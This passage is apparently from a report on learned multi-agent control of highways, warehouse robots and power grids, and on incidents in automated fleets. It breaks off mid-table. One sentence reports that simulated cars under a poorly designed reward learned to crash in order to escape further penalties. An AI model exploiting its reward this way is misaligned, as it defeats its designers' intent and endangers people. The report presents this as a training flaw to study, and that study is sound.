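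*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a separate evaluation from the University of Tennessee, used a better method. It used crash records from other Nashville highways to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. Gu and Han estimated 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes, 10.4% fewer crashes with suspected minor injuries and 3.8% fewer with only property damage. Adding up all their severity categories gives about 6% fewer crashes than predicted.

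Gu and Han's best-known figure, an 18.1% reduction, applies only to crashes with suspected serious injuries. The US Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) mistakenly reports it as the decline in all crashes. Gu and Han predicted 29 suspected-serious-injury crashes, so an 18.1% reduction means 24 occurred, and chance could easily produce that difference. Their table gives 34 instead of 24, which would be an increase. Seven fatal crashes occurred against a prediction of about three, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

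The evaluations also disagree about travel times and value for money.

| | State's final report | Gu and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 7% fewer primary crashes, 10% fewer rear-end crashes | About 6% fewer than predicted, 14% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Travel time | Almost unchanged, with 8% more traffic | Westbound peak trips rose from 27.9 to 31.9 minutes, eastbound from 24.3 to 25.3 |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $4.98 | $1.13 |

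The state's calculation includes savings from reduced delays and assumes a 15-year life. Gu and Han found that delays had increased, so they counted only crash-related savings, and they assumed a ten-year life.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot separate

Interstate 24 changed in many other ways at about the same time. The overhead signs began showing speed limits and lane closures on the same day. The state lengthened several ramps, and peak speeds near one of them rose by 19.2%. It also built emergency pull-offs and installed new sensors. Drivers may have needed time to get used to the signs.

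The longer travel times are equally hard to attribute. Westbound peak trips were already getting longer by about three minutes a year before the signs went up. They reached 32.5 minutes in the first year with the signs and fell to 31.4 in the second. Congestion also began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which Gu and Han think is probably due to the system's cautious settings. They also found that drivers in the fast lanes often ignored the limits, especially on the morning drive into Nashville.

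A single year of crash data can be misleading. Gu and Han counted 97 secondary crashes in the year before the signs, 78 in the first year with them and 96 in the second.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the learned policy on crashes. Gu and Han deliberately evaluated the signs as a whole and did not examine the algorithms. Signs that use no learning may reduce crashes by similar amounts. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues cites a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after variable speed limits were introduced, and most such systems follow fixed rules.

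A fairer test would alternate the learned policy and the old rules from week to week, so that road works and traffic growth affected both equally. But crashes are so rare that, at the rates in the table above, the test would need about 40 months with each algorithm, or more than six years in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% difference. Missed warnings are much more frequent, so they can show a difference within weeks, although fewer missed warnings may not mean proportionally fewer crashes.

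### One hundred cars in morning traffic

In November 2022, sixteen months before the learned policy took over the signs, researchers tested learned controllers in 100 cars on the same road. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the controllers, which were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves and save fuel. When traffic ahead slows, a car that has left a larger gap can slow gently, so the drivers behind don't have to brake hard.

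The researchers trained a single agent and copied it to all the cars, so the cars had not learned to coordinate as a team. The cars did not communicate with each other, but a central server sent them target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old. In training, one simulated car followed a recording of a real drive on Interstate 24, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it.

The first reward penalised only the car's own fuel use and acceleration, so simulated cars learned to crash to avoid further penalties. The crashes stopped in a later version, in which the reward also counted the fuel used by the cars behind, and the agent had more information and trained over longer periods.

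In the real cars, the learned policy could change only two settings of the factory's adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the following distance (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). It could not directly control the brakes or accelerator, and the cruise control still kept the car at a distance from the one ahead. A fixed rule also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and to between 20 and 73 mph overall. If a car was driving at 40 mph and the policy requested 65, the setting rose only to 45. A human driver steered every car, and the researchers had trained 170 drivers for the week.

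The main fleet and a smaller group of test cars changed from day to day:

| Day | Learned control | Problems recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 test cars; more than 80 others used ordinary cruise control | Delayed commands, missing target speeds, a default setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday | 8 test cars; the main fleet did not run because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars, plus 10 test cars | Some locations on the eastbound side misread as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
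| Thursday | More than 80 cars, plus 10 test cars | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 cars | None listed |

Most of these faults were in the software around the policy, and simulated driving would not have revealed them. The server faults could affect the whole fleet at once, even though each car had its own controller. The factory cruise control and the drivers did not depend on that server.

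Roadside cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but they could not show how traffic would have moved on those mornings without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues therefore compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Vehicles close behind a controlled car drove at steadier speeds and used less fuel on average than those farther back. On Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

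This fits the idea that the cars smoothed the traffic, but the vehicles near a controlled car may simply have been in denser traffic, where vehicles are closer together. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their often-quoted 9% improvement in fuel economy comes from a simulation in which 4% of the vehicles were controlled. In the camera data for the whole week and both directions, controlled cars accounted for only about 1% of the recorded positions. The *Smoothing Methods* page of CSL@Vanderbilt, one of the university groups involved, dates the journal version of the study to 2025.

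### Traffic signals

Learned traffic signal controllers have also been used on public roads. The largest case in recent work is *Traffic-R1*, a language model trained with reinforcement learning that controls signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. It can coordinate neighbouring intersections through messages and generate explanations for its choices. Average queues fell by more than 5%. In San Anselmo, California, an AI controller at one busy intersection cut the time drivers spent in traffic by about 30%, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). Because that trial covered only one intersection, it provides no evidence about coordination between controllers.

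Most other studies that name real places or use real traffic data are still simulations. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.9% to 19.9% less delay than with conventional signals that respond to traffic, but in a simulation of Coral Gables, Florida. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 19% in total time spent on the road. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 34.4% less delay than with conventional responsive control, but it simulates only one intersection and leaves coordination to future work.

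A policy trained in simulation often performs worse on the street, because real drivers, sensors and weather differ from the simulated ones. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, try to make the simulator more realistic with records from the place where the signals will operate. Their method works as follows:

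1. A signal in the simulator chooses an action.
2. A model trained on the real records predicts what traffic at that intersection would look like next in reality. It also takes account of conditions and actions at neighbouring intersections.
3. A second model finds the action that would produce this result in the simulator.
4. The simulator carries out that action instead, and the signal learns from the outcome.

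Turnau and colleagues train traffic-signal policies in a simulator, replacing some actions with others whose effects are closer to those in real traffic. For example, if green lights clear fewer cars in heavy rain, the method might replace a green in the simulator with an action that clears fewer cars, so the policy learns to expect longer queues. They tested this on several road networks, but the "real" traffic with bad weather was also simulated.

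Better simulation would not be enough for deployment. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, an account of another 2026 study of learned signals, the controller would still need calibration with local data, compliance with signal-safety rules, and tests under real disturbances with human oversight.

### Why the highway systems were deployable

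The speed-limit signs and the 100 cars both used frozen policies, which engineers could test before release. When engineers found a fault, they could correct the surrounding software without waiting for the policy to learn from live traffic.

Both policies also had few possible actions, each of which people could understand, so short rules were enough to check and correct the outputs. This would be much harder for a policy that controlled dozens of motors at once.

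Both trials also had simple fallbacks. A sign could return to the ordinary speed limit or to the rules the state already used, and a test car could return to its factory cruise control. Human drivers also had a chance to prevent a collision if the policy made a bad decision. If a sign wrongly shows 70 ahead of a jam, drivers lose a warning, but they can still see the brake lights in front of them.

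These conditions made deployment possible but did not solve the problem of a failing agent. The software on Interstate 24 fills in missing sensor readings before passing the data to the policy, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how well the other signs perform when one fails or shows the wrong speed limit.

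## How far learned control has gone in warehouses and power grids

The highway trials relied on human drivers to notice when a learned policy made a bad choice. Warehouse robots and power lines have no drivers, so fixed software or control-room staff have to catch mistakes. Warehouses run large robot fleets every day, and companies have begun to add learned models to the software that manages them. But for both warehouses and transmission grids, the published tests of teams of agents with learned policies took place in simulators.

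### How conventional planners keep robots apart

In 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 buildings. A planner for such a fleet typically treats the floor as a set of connected locations and divides time into steps. It has to prevent two robots from occupying the same location at the same time and two neighbouring robots from trying to swap places.

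The simplest approach plans one robot at a time. The planner finds robot A's shortest route and reserves each location on it for the time A will be there. It then plans robot B's route around those reservations. This is fast, but the result depends on the order in which the robots are planned. If A needs 12 seconds to clear a narrow aisle and B needs 4, sending A first can make B wait 12 seconds, while sending B first makes A wait only 4. With ten robots, there are about 3.6 million possible orders.

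Conflict-based search does without a fixed order:

1. It finds the shortest route for each robot as if the others were not there.
2. It looks for a conflict, such as A and B both reaching a crossing at second 8.
3. It creates two alternatives. One bars A from the crossing at second 8, and the other bars B.
4. In each alternative, it replans only the robot with the new restriction.
5. It continues with the alternative that has the lowest total travel time, until it reaches one without conflicts.

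The basic form of this method finds the conflict-free routes with the lowest total travel time. But each conflict can double the number of alternatives, so large fleets need faster methods that accept slightly longer routes. According to *DEEPFLEET* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), conventional planners often perform well with simplified robots but scale poorly when they must account for how real robots accelerate and turn.

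Real robots also run late, which makes a timed plan wrong. A reserve-or-wait rule, like the reservation system described earlier, can still prevent collisions.

### What DeepFleet predicts

DeepFleet is a group of four models that Amazon trained on data from real warehouse operations to forecast the movement of all the robots on a floor. The training used no reward for good performance, so it is imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The models therefore learn the existing control software's behavior, including its flaws.

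Amazon's researchers tested the models on seven days of records from seven floors that they had left out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds.

| Model's view of the floor | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot and its surroundings | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
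| The whole floor as an image | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| The floor as a network of locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If a set of trips takes 100 minutes and would take 80 on an empty floor, the congestion delay is 20%. An error of 3.4% would put the forecast between 19.3% and 20.7%, while the image model's error would put it at about 57%. The models differ in size and training data as well as design, so the table is only a rough guide to which design is best.

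Forecasts with an average position error of 8.7 metres are far too inaccurate for preventing collisions. When the researchers use the most accurate model to simulate a floor, a fixed reserve-or-wait rule prevents collisions instead. The forecasts are better suited to warning a planner that an area is about to become congested.

Amazon's accounts of how it uses DeepFleet differ. In its 2025 announcement, Amazon said that the model "will coordinate the movement of robots" and cut their travel time by 10%. In a later article, it said that the model could already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and described the 10% as an efficiency gain. In the technical paper, Amazon's researchers test only forecasts and describe warehouse applications as still in development. The evidence for the forecasts is therefore good, but no published trial supports the 10% figure.

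Good forecasts also don't guarantee good routing. Nobody acted on the forecasts during the seven test days, so the test didn't measure how rerouting would affect congestion. If a planner sends 50 robots away from a predicted jam, they may cause a new one somewhere else. The open-loop test on Interstate 24 had the same limitation.

### Learning inside a conventional planner

A learned model can also make just one of the decisions within a conventional planner. In March 2026 MIT News described such a system from MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse automation company. A network trained by reinforcement learning decides which robots go first, and a fast conventional algorithm plans their routes. Symbotic reports 25% more throughput on average in simulated dense warehouses, and a larger gain in denser ones. But the baseline was a random priority order, so the figure doesn't show how much better the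 network is than a rule written by an expert.

*Late Autumn* (2026) took learning out of the control loop. It used language models that write code to adapt a conventional planner to a model of one existing warehouse. The study ran 600 evaluations and retested the best versions on seven other configurations. Warehouses differ in layout, fleet size and demand, but each runs much the same process every day, so a planner made for one site can be worthwhile. Engineers could also review the modified code before using it, which they can't do in the same way with a trained network.

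### Assigning chutes to parcels

In Amazon's sorting centres, robots carry parcels to chutes, each of which serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, some of its parcels have to go round again. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, trained a team to assign the chutes. Each agent is a destination instead of a robot. It observes how many of its parcels have gone round again, how many chutes it has and how many are free, and it can ask for up to ten more. Its reward at each step is

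r = −(parcels going round again) − 2 × (new chutes)

The agents can't all have what they want, because they share a limited number of chutes. Suppose two chutes are free and the learned value estimates are as follows:

| New chutes | Value for destination X | Value for destination Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −30 |
| 1 | −15 | −12 |
| 2 | −10 | −8 |

Each destination's value is highest when it gets both chutes. An optimisation program adds up the values for every permitted combination and chooses the one with the highest total. Here that is one chute each, for a total of −27, compared with −40 if X gets both and −48 if Y does. The program therefore makes the final decision centrally, and the fixed limit on the number of chutes holds whatever the network has learned.

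To help the team cope with unusual mixes of parcels, Liu and colleagues divided four years of records into 21 groups by week of the year. During training, a second network predicted which group would give the lowest reward for the current assignment, and the team learned from parcels drawn from that group. The method resembles the congestion program that later trained traffic signals.

In a small simulation with 10 chutes and 20 destinations, 2.16% of parcels recirculated after ordinary training and 0.56% after robust training. Both teams trained on the same nine groups of parcel data, so broader data can't explain the difference. Choosing groups at random gave 1.56%, which suggests that choosing the hardest ones mattered. Policies that specialised in a single group did only slightly better than the robust one, at 0.53%. Robust training increased the number of parcels sorted by only 1.6%,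 because the ordinary team already sorted almost all of them.

A larger simulation had 187 chutes and 120 destinations. Robust training reduced the rate of parcels going round again by 80% and the number of such parcels by 34%, and it raised throughput by 5.6%. This comparison was less fair because the ordinary team had trained on only one year of data. Liu and colleagues published only relative changes, for confidentiality. They used historical parcel patterns, but the policy did not control a real sorting centre.

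### Robots with human pickers

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, studied warehouses where vehicles carry orders and pickers put items on them. Most of the researchers worked at Dematic, which makes warehouse systems. Their method has three levels:

1. A manager network assigns each vehicle and picker to a zone, such as an aisle.
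2. Each worker's own policy chooses a shelf location within that zone.
3. A conventional route-finding algorithm takes the worker there.

The manager assigns each worker to a zone, so the worker has fewer locations to choose from. In the large warehouse, which has 22 zones, this cuts the number from 1,276 to about 58. The table compares the best fixed rule with the best of three versions of the method by the number of items picked per hour for customers' orders.

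| Simulated warehouse | Best fixed rule | Best team with a manager | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pickers, small | 901 | 1,031 | 14% |
| Human pickers, medium | 1,098 | 1,242 | 13% |
| Human pickers, large | 1,230 | 1,371 | 11% |
| Human pickers, two separate halls | 677 | 804 | 19% |
| Robot pickers, small | 53 | 67 | 27% |
| Robot pickers, large | 67 | 86 | 28% |

Dematic uses the fixed rules for human pickers in practice, so they are a more convincing comparison than a random order. The manager did not always help: in the small warehouse with human pickers, separate learned policies without a manager reached 1,053. Parameter sharing caused trouble again with the robot pickers. Without a manager, teams with shared networks picked less than teams with separate ones because identical policies often led to collisions or deadlocks.

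The "human" pickers were also simulated agents, and each always followed its policy. Real pickers get tired, take breaks and ignore instructions that make no sense to them. The reward favoured fast picking and did not count how far people walked. Krnjaic and colleagues leave travel distance and employees' welfare to future work.

More recent research still depends on synthetic data. *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework for Order Fulfillment of Tote-handling Robotic Systems* (2026) trains agents to process orders in warehouses where robots carry storage boxes, but its test cases use order volumes and robot numbers drawn at random from realistic ranges.

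### Two tasks for a team of grid controllers

A power grid has to keep the voltage everywhere close to its intended level, typically between 0.95 and 1.05 times that level (Jin, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*). Many devices can raise or lower the voltage, including the solar inverters in the simulated tests by Li and colleagues. They need to coordinate because their effects add up. Suppose the voltage on a street is 1.07 and each of three inverters can lower it by 0.05. One inverter would bring it down to 1.02, which is within range, but if all three respond to the same high reading, it drops to 0.92, which is too low.

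Another task is network switching, which changes how lines, generators and consumers connect at substations. Each can connect to one of two metal bars, and moving some of them to the other bar changes the paths that power can take, which may relieve an overloaded line. Switching costs almost nothing, whereas changing the output of power stations means paying their owners. But the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of connections. If mirror images count once, seven connections have 64 arrangements and 17 have 65,536.

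Grid operators currently choose switch settings from experience because no known method can find the best settings for a large grid. Coordination is difficult because a switch change that helps in one operator's area can overload a line in another.

### How well learned controllers run a simulated grid

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a set of test tasks developed with transmission operators, including RTE in France. It has 32 switching tasks and 7 tasks in which the controller changes the output of generators and batteries. The controller must keep the grid running for a simulated month, making a decision every five minutes. Some tasks include planned maintenance or sudden line failures. Another 64 versions of the switching tasks add safety constraints, such as meeting all demand and limiting overloads.

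RL2Grid uses a single controller for the whole grid. Its main measure is survival, the share of the month that passes before the grid collapses. The table shows results for PPO, the single-agent method on which MAPPO is based. PPO could choose from only 50 switching actions, which the researchers had selected for their tendency to keep the grid running.

| Simulated grid | Switching, PPO alone | Switching, idle unless a line is near its limit | Switching, return to original layout when safe | Changing power output |
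|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% | 17% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and failures | 6% | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% | 25% |

The two middle columns show results for the learned policy combined with a fixed rule based on operators' practice. These rules helped in every case, but even the best result on the larger grids corresponds to a collapse after about nine days. Longer training might improve the scores, since the researchers stopped each training run after 48 hours.

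On the smallest grid, adding safety constraints made the controller perform poorly and overload lines even more than the unconstrained controllers did. The researchers suspect that it had trouble learning the task at all. Penalising unsafe behaviour in training therefore cannot replace a guard that blocks it.

### Dividing the grid among a team

A follow-up paper, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), divides the same kinds of grid among several agents. The largest grid has 118 substations and 11 regional agents, plus an agent for conventional power stations when the task is to change output. The division is uneven, since one regional agent has 52 switching actions and another has 65,706. The paper tests the trained controllers on two years of synthetic data.

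| Controller | Survival: switching, 14 substations | Survival: changing output, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Fixed rule that reconnects lines | Not tested | 34% |
| One controller that observes the whole grid (PPO) | 38% | 67% |
| Team trained with MAPPO | 79% | 58% |
| Team trained with another method | 4% (QPLEX) | 25% (MASAC) |

On the small grid, the team of agents clearly outperformed the single controller at switching. This is some of the best evidence that dividing a control problem among agents can make it easier to learn. On the 118-substation grid, however, MAPPO failed at switching. At changing output, the team learned faster, but the single controller did better after about 10 million training steps.

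The idle rule helped the single controller but harmed the team. With the rule, survival in the small switching task converged to about 20%. Marchesini and colleagues think the agents had too few chances to practise moves that require several agents to act in sequence. A safety measure that works for one controller therefore needs new tests before engineers use it in a team.

They give several reasons why switching fails on larger grids. Useful sequences of moves are rare among so many options, and an action that relieves local lines may overload distant ones. The penalty for an overload can arrive long after the action that caused it, which makes credit assignment harder. Some early mistakes also can't be undone, because a disconnected line has to stay off for a while.

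### From simulation to a control room

The largest of these test grids has 118 substations, while real transmission grids can have hundreds or thousands of connection points. The simulator calculates steady power flows realistically, but it leaves out very fast electrical changes and the detailed behaviour of protective equipment. It also allows some switching that real substations can't do.

Real operators also follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the failure of any single component. On the 118-substation grid, which has 186 lines and 62 generators, that means checking at least 248 failures for every proposed arrangement. RL2Grid uses random line failures instead, so a policy can do well in a run that never includes the failure it handles worst. A guard could test all 248 before allowing an action if the power-flow calculation were fast enough. The shielded grid controller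 described earlier checked for overloads only one step ahead.

Marchesini and colleagues state that agents trained on their benchmark are not ready for direct use in a real grid. They suggest offline simulation, safety filters and a trial in shadow mode, which resembles the open-loop test on Interstate 24. A grid operator could learn more from a shadow-mode trial than a highway operator could, because power flow after a proposed switch can be calculated more reliably than drivers' responses to a proposed change.

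Decision aids are closer to practical use. GridOptions, the control-room tool mentioned earlier, leaves the decision to the staff instead of giving a learned policy direct control. The staff still need enough time and information to reject a bad suggestion.

### Why a grid is harder to hand over

| | Warehouse | Transmission grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Late orders, jams, damaged robots, possible injury where people work nearby | Damaged equipment or a blackout, which can endanger lives |
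| Time to intervene | Seconds before a collision, often minutes before a serious jam | Seconds or less for some frequency problems, minutes for many line overloads |
| Simulator | Known layout and plentiful movement records, but human workers are hard to model | Well-understood power flows, but missing fast effects and limited public data |
| Safe stop | Robots can usually halt | No equivalent |

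Congestion or collisions among warehouse robots can force costly shutdowns while people fix the problem by hand, according to Tech Briefs. But operators can usually accept late deliveries in exchange for safety, so they can try a learned policy in one part of a building and stop the robots if the policy behaves strangely.

When a grid controller stops acting, the grid keeps running, and demand and generation keep changing. In the small switching test, the grid collapsed after about five days on average when the controller did nothing. In the simulator, a line that stays overloaded for more than 10 to 15 minutes disconnects automatically. Its power then flows through other lines, which may also overload. Returning to the original layout isn't always safe either, because the overload may have started there. A grid operator therefore needs a second controller, or trained staff, who can take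 over at any moment. Staff who rarely run the grid themselves may lose the practice they need to take over.

### Obstacles that have little to do with safety

In a warehouse, a central computer usually tracks all the robots and can communicate with them. One of the main attractions of cooperative MARL, that agents can decide independently from partial views, is therefore less useful there. A company can add a learned forecast or priority rule to a planner that already works instead of replacing it, which may be why recent industrial projects have taken this approach.

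Training also takes time and has to suit the site. Krnjaic and colleagues trained for 10,000 simulated episodes in each experiment. Liu and colleagues needed about 924 hours on a machine with 64 virtual processors to train their chute policy when they checked every parcel group at each step, though their predictor made training much faster. A company that changes its layout may have to repeat some of this work. Fixed rules need tuning too, and Krnjaic and colleagues cite the work involved as a reason to use learning instead.

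Jin adds that many existing grid control systems were not designed to work with machine learning. Some operators plan switching and changes in power output together, while others plan them separately, so a controller built for one approach may not suit the other. Engineers also disagree about how often switches can operate without wearing out, which makes it hard to account for wear even from switching that is treated as harmless.

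Learned control faces stronger competition from existing methods in warehouses than in power grids. Warehouse planners are already good, so a learned team has to beat them by enough to justify the change. Conventional methods are much weaker at switching in large grids, which leaves more room for improvement. But there are no reliable expert solutions to switching problems for a neural network to imitate, and the learned teams tested so far fail at switching in large grids.

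## Incidents in automated fleets and networks that share control software

Conventional control software already runs large fleets of warehouse robots and driverless taxis, as well as thousands of solar inverters, and in some of these systems many units have failed together. None of the systems in this section is publicly known to have used cooperative learned policies, so their failures are not direct evidence about MARL. But they show how large numbers of automated units can fail at once, which simulations of learned teams seldom capture. MARTA's training, for example, disables one agent at a time.

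The incidents involve three mechanisms. Many units can fail from a common cause, one unit's failure can spread to others, and a stop that is safe for one vehicle can be dangerous when a hundred make it at once.

### A collision that spread

In the warehouses of Ocado, a British online supermarket, robots drive on top of a grid and lift boxes of groceries from the stacks below. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Erith, in south-east London, and a fire broke out. About 800 staff left the building before the first crews arrived, according to the London Fire Brigade (2021). Around 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. There were no reported injuries.

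Ocado cancelled thousands of orders. The site handled up to 150,000 a week, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*, but the fire damaged only a small section. Robots were working on the grid again within ten days (Ocado Group, 2021).

Ocado said only that the collision appeared to have caused the fire, in a statement quoted in Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*. The fire brigade's notice from the following day lists the cause as under investigation. Neither public account explains why the robots collided, so the original fault could have been in the control software, a single robot or the grid.

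The collision at Erith became a major incident because of the physical layout the robots shared. They worked close together on one structure, above densely packed goods. A fire can spread in such a layout without any collision, as it did in 2019, when Ocado's Andover warehouse burned down after an electrical fault. Retail Systems' *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision* reports that the sprinklers at Erith came on as planned. Sprinklers work independently of the control software.

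### Solar plants with the same settings

At 11:21 a.m. on 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cleared it within a twentieth of a second. The power station lost 192 megawatts (MW) of output. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost another 1,112 MW, about a quarter of the solar power on the Texas grid at the time.

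*Odessa Disturbance* (2021), an investigation by NERC and Texas RE, which oversee grid reliability, found that the solar plants' own controls and protective devices had reduced their output, and that the short circuit had not disconnected any of the plants.

| What happened at the solar plants | Lost output (MW) |
|---|---|
| Inverters lost synchronism with the grid's voltage and shut down | 389 |
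| Inverters shut down after detecting a brief voltage spike | 269 |
| Older inverters paused at low voltage, and a plant controller slowed their return | 153 |
| Relays on one plant's internal lines responded to high voltage | 147 |
| Inverters or relays registered a low frequency | 69 |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 |

The largest loss came from two plants with inverters from the same manufacturer. Existing inverters of this type probably shut down when the timing of the grid's voltage suddenly shifts by about 10 degrees of a cycle, and by default they wait five minutes before restarting. The manufacturer told the investigators that the inverters' other protective functions were enough to prevent damage, so this shutdown setting had taken hundreds of megawatts off the grid unnecessarily.

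Some plants had similar settings because their owners followed the same reliability standard, which specifies a range of voltages and frequencies within which protective relays should not disconnect a plant. Owners commonly chose settings to comply with the standard rather than to match what their equipment could withstand, and several could not say what the settings protected. Separate companies can thus create a common cause of failure without sharing any software. Learned agents with separate neural networks would still have this weakness if engineers copied one set of safety limits to all of them.

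The immediate harm was small. The grid's frequency fell from 60 to about 59.8 hertz, and reserves made up for the lost power. But the investigators were more concerned about the unexpected behaviour of so many plants than about the size of the loss. NERC had already published four reports on similar events in California. Most owners did not know that their plants had behaved abnormally until someone asked. Several replied that their plants had "operated as designed", and the vast majority planned no changes.

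The manufacturer disabled the 10-degree setting in new inverters, but in existing ones only on request. On 4 June 2022, nine of the solar units that had gone offline in the first event went offline again, according to E&E News' *Why solar ‘tripping’ is a grid threat for renewables*. Texas RE (2022) traced other losses in the second half of 2021 mainly to control settings and poor models. It described owners as cooperative but often unaware of the problems.

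### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, and the outage disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should proceed.

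The cars coped well at first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a Waymo director told city supervisors, at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that more cars sent requests for confirmation as the outage continued into the evening, and that these requests overloaded the remote staff. Cars waited in the road for answers. Fortune (2025) reported that one resident saw five of them crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

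Such a backlog can develop suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and are keeping up with 9. If requests rise by a third, to 12 a minute, the queue grows by two cars every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front instead of seconds. Each waiting car also adds to the congestion around it.

The overload that left the cars stuck also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which was supposed to help in such cases. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco lists three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. Police officers and other responders had to move some cars themselves, and the city's emergency chief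 complained that they were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Fortune, 2026).

Waymo suspended the service that evening, had its cars park and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. The company then sent the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Shared software made this repair much faster than the one in Texas, where plant owners had to request changes one by one, but it also means that an error in an update can reach every car.

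Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, proposed in The Express Tribune that the government instead require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help with a sudden rise in requests from any cause, whereas Waymo's update deals with dark traffic signals.

### Stoppages in 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic officer's count of at least 100 stopped cars. The local fleet had more than 1,000 vehicles, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) describes some cars stopping in the fast lane instead of pulling over.

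Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days later, reports that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimum-risk" response of stopping where they were. Several drivers behind them could not avoid a collision. One passenger was trapped on an elevated road for almost two hours because neither the emergency button nor the car's phone brought effective help.

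This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause or the repairs when part of the service returned to Wuhan's outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi permits for several months and resumed them in July. A draft national standard would require cars' on-board systems to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance.

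Waymo had two more group stoppages in San Francisco. On 4 July 2026, cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, the company paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These incidents show that a fleet can have several common causes of failure, and that removing one leaves the others. Because their triggers were different from the one in December, they don't show whether the update for power outages worked.

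The stoppages also show a limit of the safety guards described earlier. A guard such as MAMPS checks that every robot can stop without a collision, but not whether a hundred stopped vehicles would block a ring road or a fire engine. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quotes analysts who said Apollo Go's "safe stop" may not have allowed for failures on this scale.

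### What testing one unit would have found

| Incident | Mechanism | What a test of one unit could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erith, 2021 | One failure spreading | Whether a damaged robot can catch fire | The collision and the spread of the fire |
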